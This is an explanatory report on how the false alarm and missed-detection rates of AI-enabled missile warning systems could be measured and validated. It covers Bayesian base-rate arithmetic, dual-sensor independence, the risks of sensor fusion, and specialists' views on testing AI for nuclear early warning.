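# Validating false alarm and missed-detection rates of AI-enabled missile warning

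## How missile warning works and what its two errors are

A missile warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that detects ballistic missile launches and tells a country's leaders whether the country is under attack. The United States and Russia built large systems during the Cold War and still operate them. A system must report a real nuclear attack within minutes without raising false alarms, even though space launches, missile tests, solar glare and faulty electronics keep producing signals that resemble an attack. Military agencies are now considering using machine learning, software that derives its rules from past examples instead of from a programmer, to sort the sensor data. The case for trusting it depends on two error rates: the false alarm rate, which is how often it would report an attack that isn't happening, and the missed-detection rate, which is how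 often it would miss a real one.

Most of the public detail concerns the American system, and much of it is old. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the whole warning chain for the Senate Armed Services Committee and described it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, wrote a 111-page instruction on missile warning, SI 534-16, in 2011 and released a redacted copy in 2018. Hayes (2026) goes through the instruction point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Hayes warns that newer rules may have replaced the instruction, but thinks the basic design still holds.

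### From a hot plume to a conference call

When a missile launches, its burning motor gives off strong infrared radiation, which a satellite detects shortly afterward. From 1970, the Defense Support Program provided these satellites. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 and is preparing to field a new generation. In the meantime, the main system is the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose crews work at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. Hart and Goldwater describe the system as comparing each heat signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar in infrared, so a match needs further evaluation.

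Radar then tracks the missile itself, whether or not its motor is still burning. In the sequence Hart and Goldwater described, coastal radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch. Radars in the far north would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later, and another radar would track the intercontinental missiles in the last phase of flight. Upgraded versions of these radars are still in use. A newer one, the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, entered operational service on December 4, 2025, according to the U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025).

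Dual phenomenology is the confirmation of a launch by two sensor types that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and radar. Something that fools an infrared sensor, such as glare off a cloud, should not also produce a radar track. Accounts differ on how strict the rule is. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that a US alert goes out only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Hart and Goldwater's account, satellite data alone could start the process, and the second sensor was a cross-check on ambiguous data. Peter L. Hays (2026), a former Pentagon space adviser, suggests in *On the Precipice* that SBIRS data alone might be enough to wake the President. (He is not the Peter Hayes who analyzed the instruction.) The looser reading seems more likely, because Saltini and her coauthors acknowledge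 inferring parts of their account from open sources, and a crew that waited for radar before telling anyone would lose minutes it may not have.

A second sensor also helps only where it has coverage. Hays notes that the military has shut down its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves the country more exposed to missiles from that direction. Under SI 534-16, infrared or radar capability is rated "green" once it covers 75 percent of the threat area, so up to a quarter of that area can be uncovered while the rating is still green.

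The time available depends on where the missile is launched. Hart and Goldwater put the flight of a land-based intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. They said a submarine-launched missile would take less time but gave no figure. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for a submarine-launched one. Satellite detection, radar confirmation, discussion among commanders and the President's decision must all happen in that time. Submarine-launched missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, as Hart and Goldwater pointed out, so the system might work at full strength only until the first impacts.

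The discussion among commanders takes the form of conference calls. In 1980 these linked four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command center and its backup in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of call:

- A **missile display conference** brings together the duty officers to evaluate a sensor report. It ends when the NORAD commander judges that the data show either a threat to North America or the absence of one.
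- A **threat assessment conference** follows if the commander thinks a threat is possible. It adds senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it can order first steps to help forces survive, such as readying aircraft for takeoff.
- A **missile attack conference** adds all the remaining senior officials, including the President. As of October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

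The names may have changed since. The 2011 instruction mentions a "National Event" and a "National Threat" conference. Hays still describes a similar escalation, from calls to assess the warning data, to missile attack conferences, to calls to oversee the transmission of nuclear orders.

### Detection, discrimination, notification

SI 534-16, as quoted by Hayes, divides warning into three roles. *Detection* means picking out an event such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise (aurora, solar glare, interference) and from known satellites. *Discrimination* means separating events that threaten US interests from those that don't, using characteristics such as launch location and direction of flight. *Notification* means sending the results to command centers, by voice or from computer to computer, so that commanders learn who launched what, when and from where.

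The instruction ties the ability to perform each role to a rate of anomalous reports. Strategic Command can adjust that relationship, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." Hart and Goldwater had made much the same point three decades earlier. They said that sensors sensitive enough to catch every launch will also detect many events that turn out to be harmless, and they called the balance a continuing problem. The instruction accepts more false reports in exchange for speed when short-range missiles are fired at forces abroad, but it demands timely, accurate and "unambiguous" warning of an attack on the United States. The word "unambiguous" recurs so often that Hayes considers the expectation misleading, if not delusional. That demand seems hard to reconcile fully with the statement that anomalous reports can never be eliminated. If they are unavoidable, somebody has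 to set a numerical limit on how many are tolerable.

A missile warning system can make two kinds of error, each with its own rate. A *false alarm* is a report of a threatening launch when there is none. A *missed detection* is a threatening launch that the system does not report in time.

False alarms and missed detections can each arise in detection, discrimination or notification. A crew that mistakes an aurora for a rocket plume has made a detection error. A crew that mistakes a foreign test flight for an attack has correctly detected a missile but made a discrimination error. Notification can also fail by itself, as in June 1980, when a faulty chip inserted nonexistent missiles into messages to the command posts while the sensors showed nothing.

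The words "in time" in the definition mean that a missed-detection rate needs a deadline. A correct report is useless if it arrives after the warhead, and may be little better if it arrives two minutes before. SI 534-16 lists ten measures for judging warning performance. The released copy leaves them blank, but Hayes relates them to delays: the time from sensor detection to report, the time needed for dual phenomenology, and the time left before impact. The deadline is much tighter for a submarine-launched missile than for one launched from a silo.

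The instruction defines its own error terms for the crews who handle regional missile warning. A "false report" is a released report of a missile event that never happened or that did not meet the release criteria. A "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but that the operator did not release. "Mistyping" covers errors such as reporting a regional missile as a strategic one, and a "double release" is one missile reported under two track numbers. These categories don't correspond exactly to false alarm and missed detection. For example, a crew that detects a regional missile but labels it strategic has released a report about a real launch, so "false report" hardly fits, yet to a commander in Nebraska the report could amount to a false alarm of nuclear attack.

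### Why a rate needs a unit

A false alarm rate of "one in ten thousand" has no clear meaning without a unit and a list of what counts as an event.

*Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, Space Systems Command, around November 2023) gives the most recent public count of candidate events. It reports that personnel tracked more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These "false alarms" are candidate tracks on an operator's screen, not warnings sent to national leaders, and most of them presumably go no further than the operator. The table lists these figures beside the conference counts from 1979.

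| What someone counted | Figure | Period | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potential missile events tracked | over 6,500 | per month, about 2023 | Sodders |
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 1979 | Hart and Goldwater |
| Display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 1979 | Hart and Goldwater |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 1979 | Hart and Goldwater |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | up to October 1980 | Hart and Goldwater |

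The 1979 system produced false alarms several times a day, about every five days, twice a year or never, depending on which row is counted. Some of the events in the rows were not errors. For example, NORAD held some of the routine conferences because somebody had moved or reconfigured a sensor.

The expected number of false alarms a year is *p* × *N*, where *p* is the probability that the system wrongly reports a harmless event as an attack and *N* is the number of harmless events in a year. If *p* were one in ten thousand, for illustration, 6,500 candidate tracks a month, or 78,000 a year, would produce about eight false alarms a year, while counting only the 78 possible threats of 1979 would give one in roughly 128 years. A vendor and a general could therefore quote the same *p* for systems whose yearly false alarm rates differ by a factor of a thousand, because they are counting different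 events.

The count of real events is just as uncertain. Sodders's figures imply about five a month (6,500 divided by 1,201). Hayes, citing a video from November 2025, gives 6 to 20 missiles in a single uneventful shift at Buckley, which is more than Sodders's figure for a whole month. The two years between the figures may explain some of the difference, and one source may use "real event" more narrowly, but neither gives a definition that would reconcile them.

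The false alarm rate per event depends on which harmless events the tester counts, and the instruction's definitions leave room for choice. A "missile event" there includes surface-to-air missiles, space launches and objects re-entering the atmosphere. A "missile threat" is any missile event that could threaten North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, allies or national security interests. Preplanned American and Canadian launches fall under a separate heading. If a system easily recognizes space launches, counting them as harmless events gives it a lower false alarm rate than leaving them out.

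The missed-detection rate has a different denominator, the number of real threatening launches. There has never been a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so any published rate for one has to come from stand-ins such as test flights, regional missiles or simulated launches. Misses are also harder to count than false alarms, because a false alarm produces a report that an operator can investigate, whereas a launch that no sensor picked up is counted only if someone learns of it another way.

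### Machine learning in the chain at the end of 2026

Missile warning has used automation for decades, and this automation is easy to confuse with machine learning. Saltini and her coauthors list automated threat assessment algorithms, which combine raw sensor feeds and characterize possible threats, among the existing parts of the US system. In September 2025 a squadron at Buckley began operationally using new software, part of a program called FORGE, to process data from the infrared satellites. Space Operations Command described the software as faster, more accurate and more automated, but did not mention machine learning. As of November 2026, early warning was still semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026).

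As far as the public record shows, deployed missile warning systems use conventional automation, and people read the results. Hayes, however, supposes that the system has "no doubt" acquired a variety of AI applications, and Saltini and her coauthors call it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US national laboratories and their overseer on nuclear matters. That work involves research tasks and the evaluation of language models, so it provides little evidence about the software that sorts satellite tracks. Classified uses may well exist, but outsiders cannot determine their error rates.

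The best-documented machine learning tool is a filter that Northrop Grumman built for the detection step in SBIRS. It scores each candidate track on dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude, and removes the tracks it classes as false before an operator sees them. The motive is that more sensitive sensors yield more false tracks, as John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 false and real tracks, Sodders reports, the filter could cut false tracks by 80 percent without discarding any real event. At the operational ratio of false to real tracks, that would leave about 240 false tracks for each real one, or some 1,300 a month.

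That result comes from a test. Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, and the missed-detection rate depends only on the real ones. If the sample had the same mix as daily operations, only about 80 were real. If the filter removes a real track at this point, an operator cannot catch the mistake, because the track never reaches the screen. The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also reported a 2025 start. No public confirmation seems to have followed. Agahi, writing in November 2026, describes the filter only as under development in 2024 and adds the condition "if successful".

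The uses of AI later in the warning chain are proposals or plans. Agahi describes software that would identify a missile's type by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known ones. The satellites that Hart and Goldwater describe did this in 1980 by simpler means. Agahi also suggests that AI could spot unusual sensor readings that point to a broken instrument. Hays expects future networks to use AI to divide up tracking among many radars and satellites and to reduce false alarms. Hays also notes that some of the newer sensors such a network would use lack the formal Defense Department certification for nuclear warning that SBIRS has.

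The most concrete proposal covers both fusion and the summary that commanders would read. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request for bids, due September 24, 2026, from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The office wants software that merges radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores, for use by human analysts or, in some configurations, automated workflows. How far such automation could reach into nuclear warning is unclear, since Strategic Command promised in a 2025 statement to Congress, which Hays quotes, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision on nuclear use. The request covers space and missile threats in general, and Peck discusses it mostly in terms of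 missile defense.

Peck reports that systems must deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Bidders should also show "significant" improvement over existing systems in detecting and characterizing events. Peck gives no maximum false alarm or missed-detection rate, and the baseline bidders must beat is not public.

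## Why most alarms are false even when the detector is good

Even if a bidder published both error rates, a commander could not tell from them alone how likely an alarm is to be real. That probability, the *positive predictive value*, also depends on the *base rate*, which is how often real attacks occur among the events the system judges. If attacks are rare enough, even a detector with very low error rates will produce mostly false alarms.

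Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how police in Cardiff used facial-recognition software on about 170,000 football fans in 2017. The software flagged 2,470 of them as possible criminals, and 2,297 of those flags were wrong. It wrongly flagged only about 1.4 percent of the crowd, but 93 percent of its flags were false because the police were looking for so few of the fans.

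### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship. Write *A* for an attack, *N* for no attack and *E* for the evidence, which here is an alarm. P(*A* | *E*) means the probability of an attack given the alarm. The probability that an attack and an alarm both occur equals P(*A* | *E*) × P(*E*), and it also equals P(*E* | *A*) × P(*A*). The same holds with *N* in place of *A*. Dividing the equation for *A* by the equation for *N* cancels P(*E*) and leaves:

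P(*A* | *E*) / P(*N* | *E*) = [P(*A*) / P(*N*)] × [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *N*)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the alarm, calculated from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the alarm is during an attack than without one, so for a simple detector it is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate per event. The posterior odds are the odds of an attack once the alarm has sounded. Posterior odds of 1 to 9 correspond to a positive predictive value of 1 in 10.

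Northrop Grumman's filter kept every real satellite track in its test and a fifth of the false ones, so a real track was five times as likely to pass as a false one. But false tracks outnumber real ones so heavily that a track that passes is still almost certainly false.

### One real alarm in 3,000

Suppose, for illustration, that a system evaluates 3,000 harmless events a year and wrongly reports 1 in 1,000 of them as an attack. It detects 99 percent of real attacks, and the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. On average, the system then produces three false alarms and 0.00099 real ones a year, so about 1 alarm in 3,000 is real.

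The odds form gives the same answer. Roughly one event in 3 million is an attack, and the likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 3,000, so an attack is still very unlikely even though the alarm has made the odds 990 times higher.

Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 percent would barely change this, since the likelihood ratio would only rise from 990 to 1,000. The false alarm rate matters far more. For half the alarms to be real, the chance of a false alarm per event would have to fall to about 3 in 10 million, some 3,000 times lower than in the example. For 99 percent of them to be real, it would have to fall to about 3 in a billion.

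These figures change a lot in a crisis. Suppose the chance of an attack in a single week is 1 percent, about 500 times the weekly chance in the peacetime example. The system classifies about 58 harmless events that week, so it should produce 0.058 false alarms and 0.0099 real ones, which means about 1 alarm in 7 is real. If the chance of an attack were 10 percent, nearly two thirds of alarms would be real with the same detector. In the 1 percent week, half the alarms would be real if the false alarm chance were about 1 in 6,000 per event. A crisis could also bring more missile tests and exercises, though, and if the number of harmless events doubled, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 1 in 7 to 1 in 13.

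A machine learning model trained on equal numbers of real and false tracks has in effect learned a base rate of one half, so its scores need correcting for the actual base rate before anyone reads them as probabilities.

The number of missiles an alarm reports is also evidence of whether the attack is real. The Arms Control Association recounts how Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during a false alarm in September 1983, refused to pass on the report because he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. In Bayesian terms, he judged that a display of five missiles had a likelihood ratio well below one. If a false alarm were 50 times more likely than a real attack to show so few, the probability that an alarm in the crisis week was real would drop from 1 in 7 to about 1 in 300. But an officer who reasoned this way would also dismiss a real attack that began with a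 few missiles.

### Adding a second sensor

Likelihood ratios multiply, so a second sensor can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. If radar wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 of the infrared false alarms and correctly confirms 99 percent of the real attacks, it contributes another factor of 990. In the peacetime example, about 1 confirmed alarm in 4 is then real, and false alarms on both sensors occur about once in 330 years instead of three times a year. In the 1 percent crisis week, more than 99 percent of confirmed alarms are real. The detection rate falls slightly, from 99 percent to 98, because both sensors have to detect the attack.

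Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, worked through a larger version with hypothetical figures for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon. In this version, there are three independent warning systems, each of which gives two false warnings a year and has a 95 percent chance of warning of a real attack.

| Systems that must agree | Average time between false warnings | Chance of warning of a real attack |
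| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of three | 2 months | 99.99 percent |
| Any two of three | 4,200 years | 99.3 percent |
| All three | 800 million years | 85.7 percent |

Requiring all three systems to agree would miss about one attack in seven. To reduce these misses, Turner let a system confirm a warning on weaker evidence than it needs to start one. With that change, the three-system rule catches 99.6 percent of attacks and gives a false warning once every 24,000 years.

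Barbara Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, applied similar reasoning to the real American system. Marsh, a Navy lieutenant writing a master's thesis, wanted to know how long it would take for two false alarms to overlap and look like confirmation. NORAD's conference records gave a rate of about one false alarm a year, with a false alarm defined as a threat assessment conference about a threat that did not exist. Marsh assumed that false alarms arrive at random and independently of each other, so that the waiting time between them follows an exponential distribution. For an intercontinental missile, the second alarm had to start within 27 minutes of the first to leave three minutes for carrying out a launch order. The probability of that is:

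1 − e^(−27/525,600) ≈ 27/525,600 ≈ 0.000051

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. At one false alarm a year, the expected wait is 1 divided by 0.000051, or about 19,000 years. For submarine-launched missiles the window is only nine minutes, and the wait rises to 58,400 years.

Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never retaliate by accident under what the thesis calls "launch-under-attack", which requires both kinds of sensor to agree. Under what it calls "launch-on-warning", where one kind is enough, the wait could be as short as a year. (Both policies mean launching before any warhead has exploded, which many authors call launch on warning.)

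Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, also used NORAD's data but found a much higher risk. They estimated that, under a launch-on-warning posture, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the assumptions. Marsh assumed peacetime conditions and required a second sensor. According to Marsh, Sennott and Crissey's earlier simulation counted every conference called to evaluate a possible threat, and they assumed that war follows if a crew takes too long to resolve one.

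Some evidence suggests that the confirmation rule loosens in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes in its appendix the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared sensors, radar and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so in a crisis, when strategic intelligence was already positive, one sensor could be enough. There is some logic to this, because strategic intelligence serves as the prior odds. In the illustrative crisis week it raises the odds of attack about 500-fold, roughly as much as a sensor does. But an alarm from one sensor in that week is still false six times out of seven, too often to justify high confidence. Blair also reported that NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor outage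 in a nuclear crisis as a positive indication, so an ordinary equipment fault could have counted as evidence of attack.

### When one cause reaches both sensors

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the two sensors err independently, which Marsh simply assumed. Independence here means that, when there is no attack, a false alarm on the infrared satellite does not make one on the radar any more likely.

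If instead 1 false alarm in 100 appears on both sensors, and there is one false alarm a year, the average wait for a double false alarm is about 100 years, not 19,000. With *c* as the share of false alarms that appear on both, the yearly rate of double false alarms is roughly *c* + 0.000051. Shared causes produce most double false alarms once *c* exceeds about 1 in 20,000. Even at 1 in 1,000, the wait is only about 950 years. The 19,000-year figure therefore depends almost entirely on *c*, which Marsh did not estimate, and no public estimate of it seems to exist.

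The thesis gives some reason to think the assumption is weak. In each of the false alarms on which the one-a-year rate is based, the sensor sites' own displays showed no sign of a launch, so the errors seem to have arisen later in the chain, where data from different sensors are combined. Marsh also acknowledged that the system's complexity protects only against isolated failures.

A *common-cause failure* is one fault or condition that makes supposedly independent safeguards fail together. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Barrett identifies two kinds of event that dual phenomenology cannot screen out. One is a fault outside the sensors, such as the chip that failed in June 1980. The other is a real launch that looks like an attack in both satellite and radar data, such as a long-range missile with a conventional warhead. The second seems the harder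 problem because both sensors have correctly detected a missile, and their agreement is little evidence of why somebody launched it.

Adding redundant sensors does not necessarily reduce false alarms. *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Hayes, 2018) summarizes a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary. Carter thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to all give false reports at once unless they shared a failure mode. He saw a confusing mix of true and false data as the more realistic danger, since conflicting readings were normal in the warning system. He warned that too many sensors could make both false alarms and missed detections more likely, because they add conflicting information and complicate the processing. Hayes also describes a case from October 1962, when a radar crew in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba. The crew made the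 report because a software test simulated a launch just as a satellite appeared on the screen. Other radars that should have provided a check were not working.

Correlated errors within a single system can also increase false warnings. Turner's hypothetical system issues a warning when it counts 11 launch detections within five minutes. With 20.6 independent false detections an hour, it issues two false warnings a year. If the same number of false detections arrive in pairs, because one natural event triggers two sensors and the software fails to match them, it issues 149 a year. If they arrive in threes, it issues over 1,000. A test that reported only the hourly rate of false detections would give the same result in all three cases.

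### What fusion does to independence

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one judgment, and a machine learning model can do this in a way that removes the independence that dual phenomenology relies on. When the data are processed separately, infrared and radar must each cross their own threshold, so glare off a cloud fails at the radar threshold. A model trained on the combined data typically produces a single score with a single threshold. If infrared features were the most predictive in training, the model may weight them so heavily that a strong infrared signal crosses the threshold with little or no support from radar. In the illustrative example, the chance of a confirmed false alarm could then rise from 1 in a million per event back toward 1 in 1,000.

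Training labels can create a shared fault too. If the people who labeled past events relied mainly on satellite records, any harmless event that looked like a launch in those records would enter the training data as a real one. The radar data recorded at the same time would carry that label too, and the model would learn to treat that radar pattern as a sign of attack. A crew that checks the fused score against the radar display would also count the radar evidence twice, since the score already includes it.

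*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026), a review of Chinese military and technical writing by UC Berkeley students Richter and Tom, argues that Chinese research is heading in this direction. China has both early-warning radars and infrared satellites, so it could require dual phenomenology. But Richter and Tom found several studies by military-affiliated researchers, including one by staff of a missile test complex in Xinjiang, that combine measurements from different sensors into one output for recognizing ballistic missiles. This can make it hard to trace which sensor detected what. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language texts on AI, whose authors worried mainly about missed detections, an emphasis American analysts did not share.

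Richter and Tom judge that China "likely lacks" dual phenomenology safeguards, though they concede that fusion doesn't prove this and that high confidence is difficult. Their caution seems right, because research articles show what engineers have studied, and an operational system could still keep a separate radar check that no article describes. The same question applies to the Pentagon's 2026 request for software that merges radar, imagery and intelligence reports into scored alerts. The fused score would include some of the intelligence that commanders use to judge how likely an attack was before the alert.

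As Richter and Tom note, fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep working if a sensor fails. A model that had learned the true joint probabilities would do at least as well as a rule that requires two separate alarms, but it is hard to check that a model has learned them. If two channels are independent, testers can measure a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 on each and multiply to get 1 in a million. For a fused model, they have to measure the 1 in a million rate directly, which takes vastly more data.

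Richter and Tom mention "dual algorithms" as one remedy, meaning a separate assessment for each type of sensor, with a fused result that is only advisory. That would preserve much of the independence between the assessments, but probably only if the two algorithms also have separate training labels and run on separate software. Otherwise one labeling mistake or software fault could still affect both.

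### If nobody knows the base rate

This arithmetic depends on the probability of a nuclear attack, which nobody knows. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), who applied Bayes' rule to warning sensors in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, acknowledged that probabilities based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy". Published figures vary. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) put the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50 percent, or about 1 percent a year if the risk was constant. That figure includes wars that start by accident or misperception, so it is probably too high as a base rate for deliberate attack. Hellman, in a chapter on the risk that deterrence fails, considers a much lower hypothetical rate of 1 in 100 million a year. He argues that even estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude can be useful.

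The table applies that whole range to the illustrative detector. Each entry is the share of alarms that are real.

| Chance of attack | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors, with 1 false alarm in 100 shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 million per year | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 35 |
| 1 in 100 per year | 1 in 300 | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
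| 1 in 100 in one crisis week | 1 in 7 | 99 in 100 | 94 in 100 |

In every row, most alarms from a single sensor are false. Even if an attack came every year, three quarters of this detector's alarms would be false. Shared false alarms raise the proportion of alarms that are false in every row, though they matter much less in the crisis week than in peacetime.

Whether an alarm confirmed by two independent sensors is more likely real than false depends on the yearly chance of an attack. The answer changes from no to yes as that chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and informed people could defend either number. So a vendor who promises that 90 percent of alarms will be real is also making a claim about how likely an attack is, which no test of the software can check.

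Neither the number of false alarms a year nor the share that appear on both sensors depends on the base rate, so the Pentagon could set contractual limits on both without agreement on how likely war is. At one serious false alarm a year, measuring that share would take centuries. But operators see thousands of false candidate tracks a month, and a developer could check how many have a matching false track on radar. The result could replace an assumption about how often both sensors produce the same false track, though it wouldn't capture faults further along the chain.

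## Four views on whether AI warning can be validated

A contractual limit on false alarms is useful only if somebody can show that a system meets it, and specialists disagree about whether anyone could show this for AI. Some think military testing can do it. Others think no test could demonstrate the reliability nuclear warning needs. A third view is that AI only has to make fewer mistakes than the software and people it replaces, and a fourth is that what leaders plan to do about an alarm matters more than how often alarms are wrong. Nobody quoted below wants a machine to decide on a nuclear launch or says what error rate would be good enough.

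### Testing AI into service

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021) advised the US government to affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. In a footnote, it added that AI "should assist" with early warning, early launch detection and the fusion of data from several sensors. Fusion could confirm what one sensor detects and "potentially eliminate false detections." The commission also judged that existing Defense Department procedures can ensure safe and reliable AI-enabled weapons. It is fair to extend that judgment to the validation of AI warning, but the judgment itself covers only weapons, and the chapter gives no test results for warning software.

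Sarah Mineiro argued in a January 2025 debate, which Breaking Defense covered in *ChatNC3*, that the United States should use AI for missile warning if it can recognize a pattern, classify the object and determine its flight path any faster. Mineiro is a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer who has also worked for the defense company Anduril. Faster warning would leave more time to decide what to do. The military already uses AI to analyze satellite images and intercepted messages, and Mineiro saw no reason to exclude nuclear warning.

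Commanders have made similar arguments. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that advanced AI gives "decision advantage" and improves deterrence. In a statement to the Senate the following March, quoted by Hays, he promised to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making." Admiral Correll, who now leads the command, said in 2026 that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also said the country is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology.

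These statements are mostly about speed, and a faster classifier isn't necessarily more accurate. Some former officers also see speed as a danger. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in 2025 that the risks of significantly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits (quoted in Peters 2026, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*). Shanahan and Mineiro could both be right if the minutes that software saves are used for deliberation. If commanders instead come to expect an earlier decision, the faster analysis won't provide any extra time to deliberate.

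Hays says more than the commanders do about how to establish trust in AI. Hays writes that AI could make warning data clearer and more certain "if designed and operated correctly", which would leave time for longer conferences among more people. The conditions include independent audits, continuous verification, and exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. Hays also grades possible uses by risk. Monitoring the health of warning sensors is low risk, while automated threat assessment by opaque or unverified models is high risk if it cuts into human decision time. This grading helps match the proof required to the use, since a tool that wrongly flags a healthy sensor wastes some of a technician's time. But Hays, though fairly sympathetic to AI, treats the hardest part of validation as unfinished. Hays describes certifying how AI behaves in new or hostile settings as the aim of a Pentagon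 research program and a prerequisite for trusting it with existential stakes.

How reliable the software must be also depends on how closely people supervise it. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want humans in the loop, or at least on it. A human in the loop must approve each step, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. With a human on the loop, the software acts without waiting for approval, so more of its errors would get through.

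Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, expects AI to add only incremental improvements to a warning system that is already fast. Sankaran instead proposes an algorithm, trained on past false alarms, that looks for evidence that an alert is false. This use would be easier to test in one respect, because there are real false alarms to learn from but no recordings of nuclear attacks. However, serious false alarms are few, and without data from real attacks, testers could not directly measure how often the algorithm would classify a real attack as a false alarm.

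### Reliability that nobody can demonstrate

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, argued against Mineiro in the 2025 debate. He said that AI needs a lot of data, and there has been no nuclear war to supply it. AI also fails in situations outside its training data, such as a nuclear crisis. The software might perform well for years in peacetime, so that crews stop questioning it, and then go wrong in the first real crisis. Self-driving cars have abundant real data and still sometimes drive into concrete barriers and parked fire trucks. Scharre concluded that AI is "nowhere near reliable enough for applications that require zero tolerance for failures".

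The point about data is stronger for some parts of warning than for others. Satellites record real launches every day, so developers have plenty of examples of rocket plumes, but they have none of a mass nuclear attack and few that would teach software to judge why somebody launched a missile. Agahi, writing in November 2026, similarly says that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context to tell whether one is a genuine threat.

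Scharre also said that AI cannot adapt to new conditions, but that claim is now dated. General-purpose models can solve many unfamiliar problems that the models of January 2025 could not. There seems to be no public evidence on whether this progress helps a specialized classifier of infrared tracks.

Scharre presumably used "zero tolerance" to mean an error rate so low that a failure should never happen in practice. The phrase is hard to take literally, because no finite test can show that an error rate is exactly zero, and the present warning system, which has produced serious false alarms, would fail the same standard. A very low rate could be stated as a number, and the dispute would then be about whether testing can show that a system meets it.

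Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, sets out the skeptical case more fully. Even if developers collect or simulate enough launch data and the trained system classifies launches accurately, Tamburrini argues, it will still make occasional mistakes because its decisions are statistical. A single false detection of incoming missiles could lead to an unjustified nuclear launch, so people must check the system's output. Checking may take as much time as the software saved, and saving time was a main reason for using it. As a hypothetical example, if software classifies a launch in five seconds where a crew needed two minutes, and the crew then takes two minutes to check the result, the warning arrives five seconds later than before.

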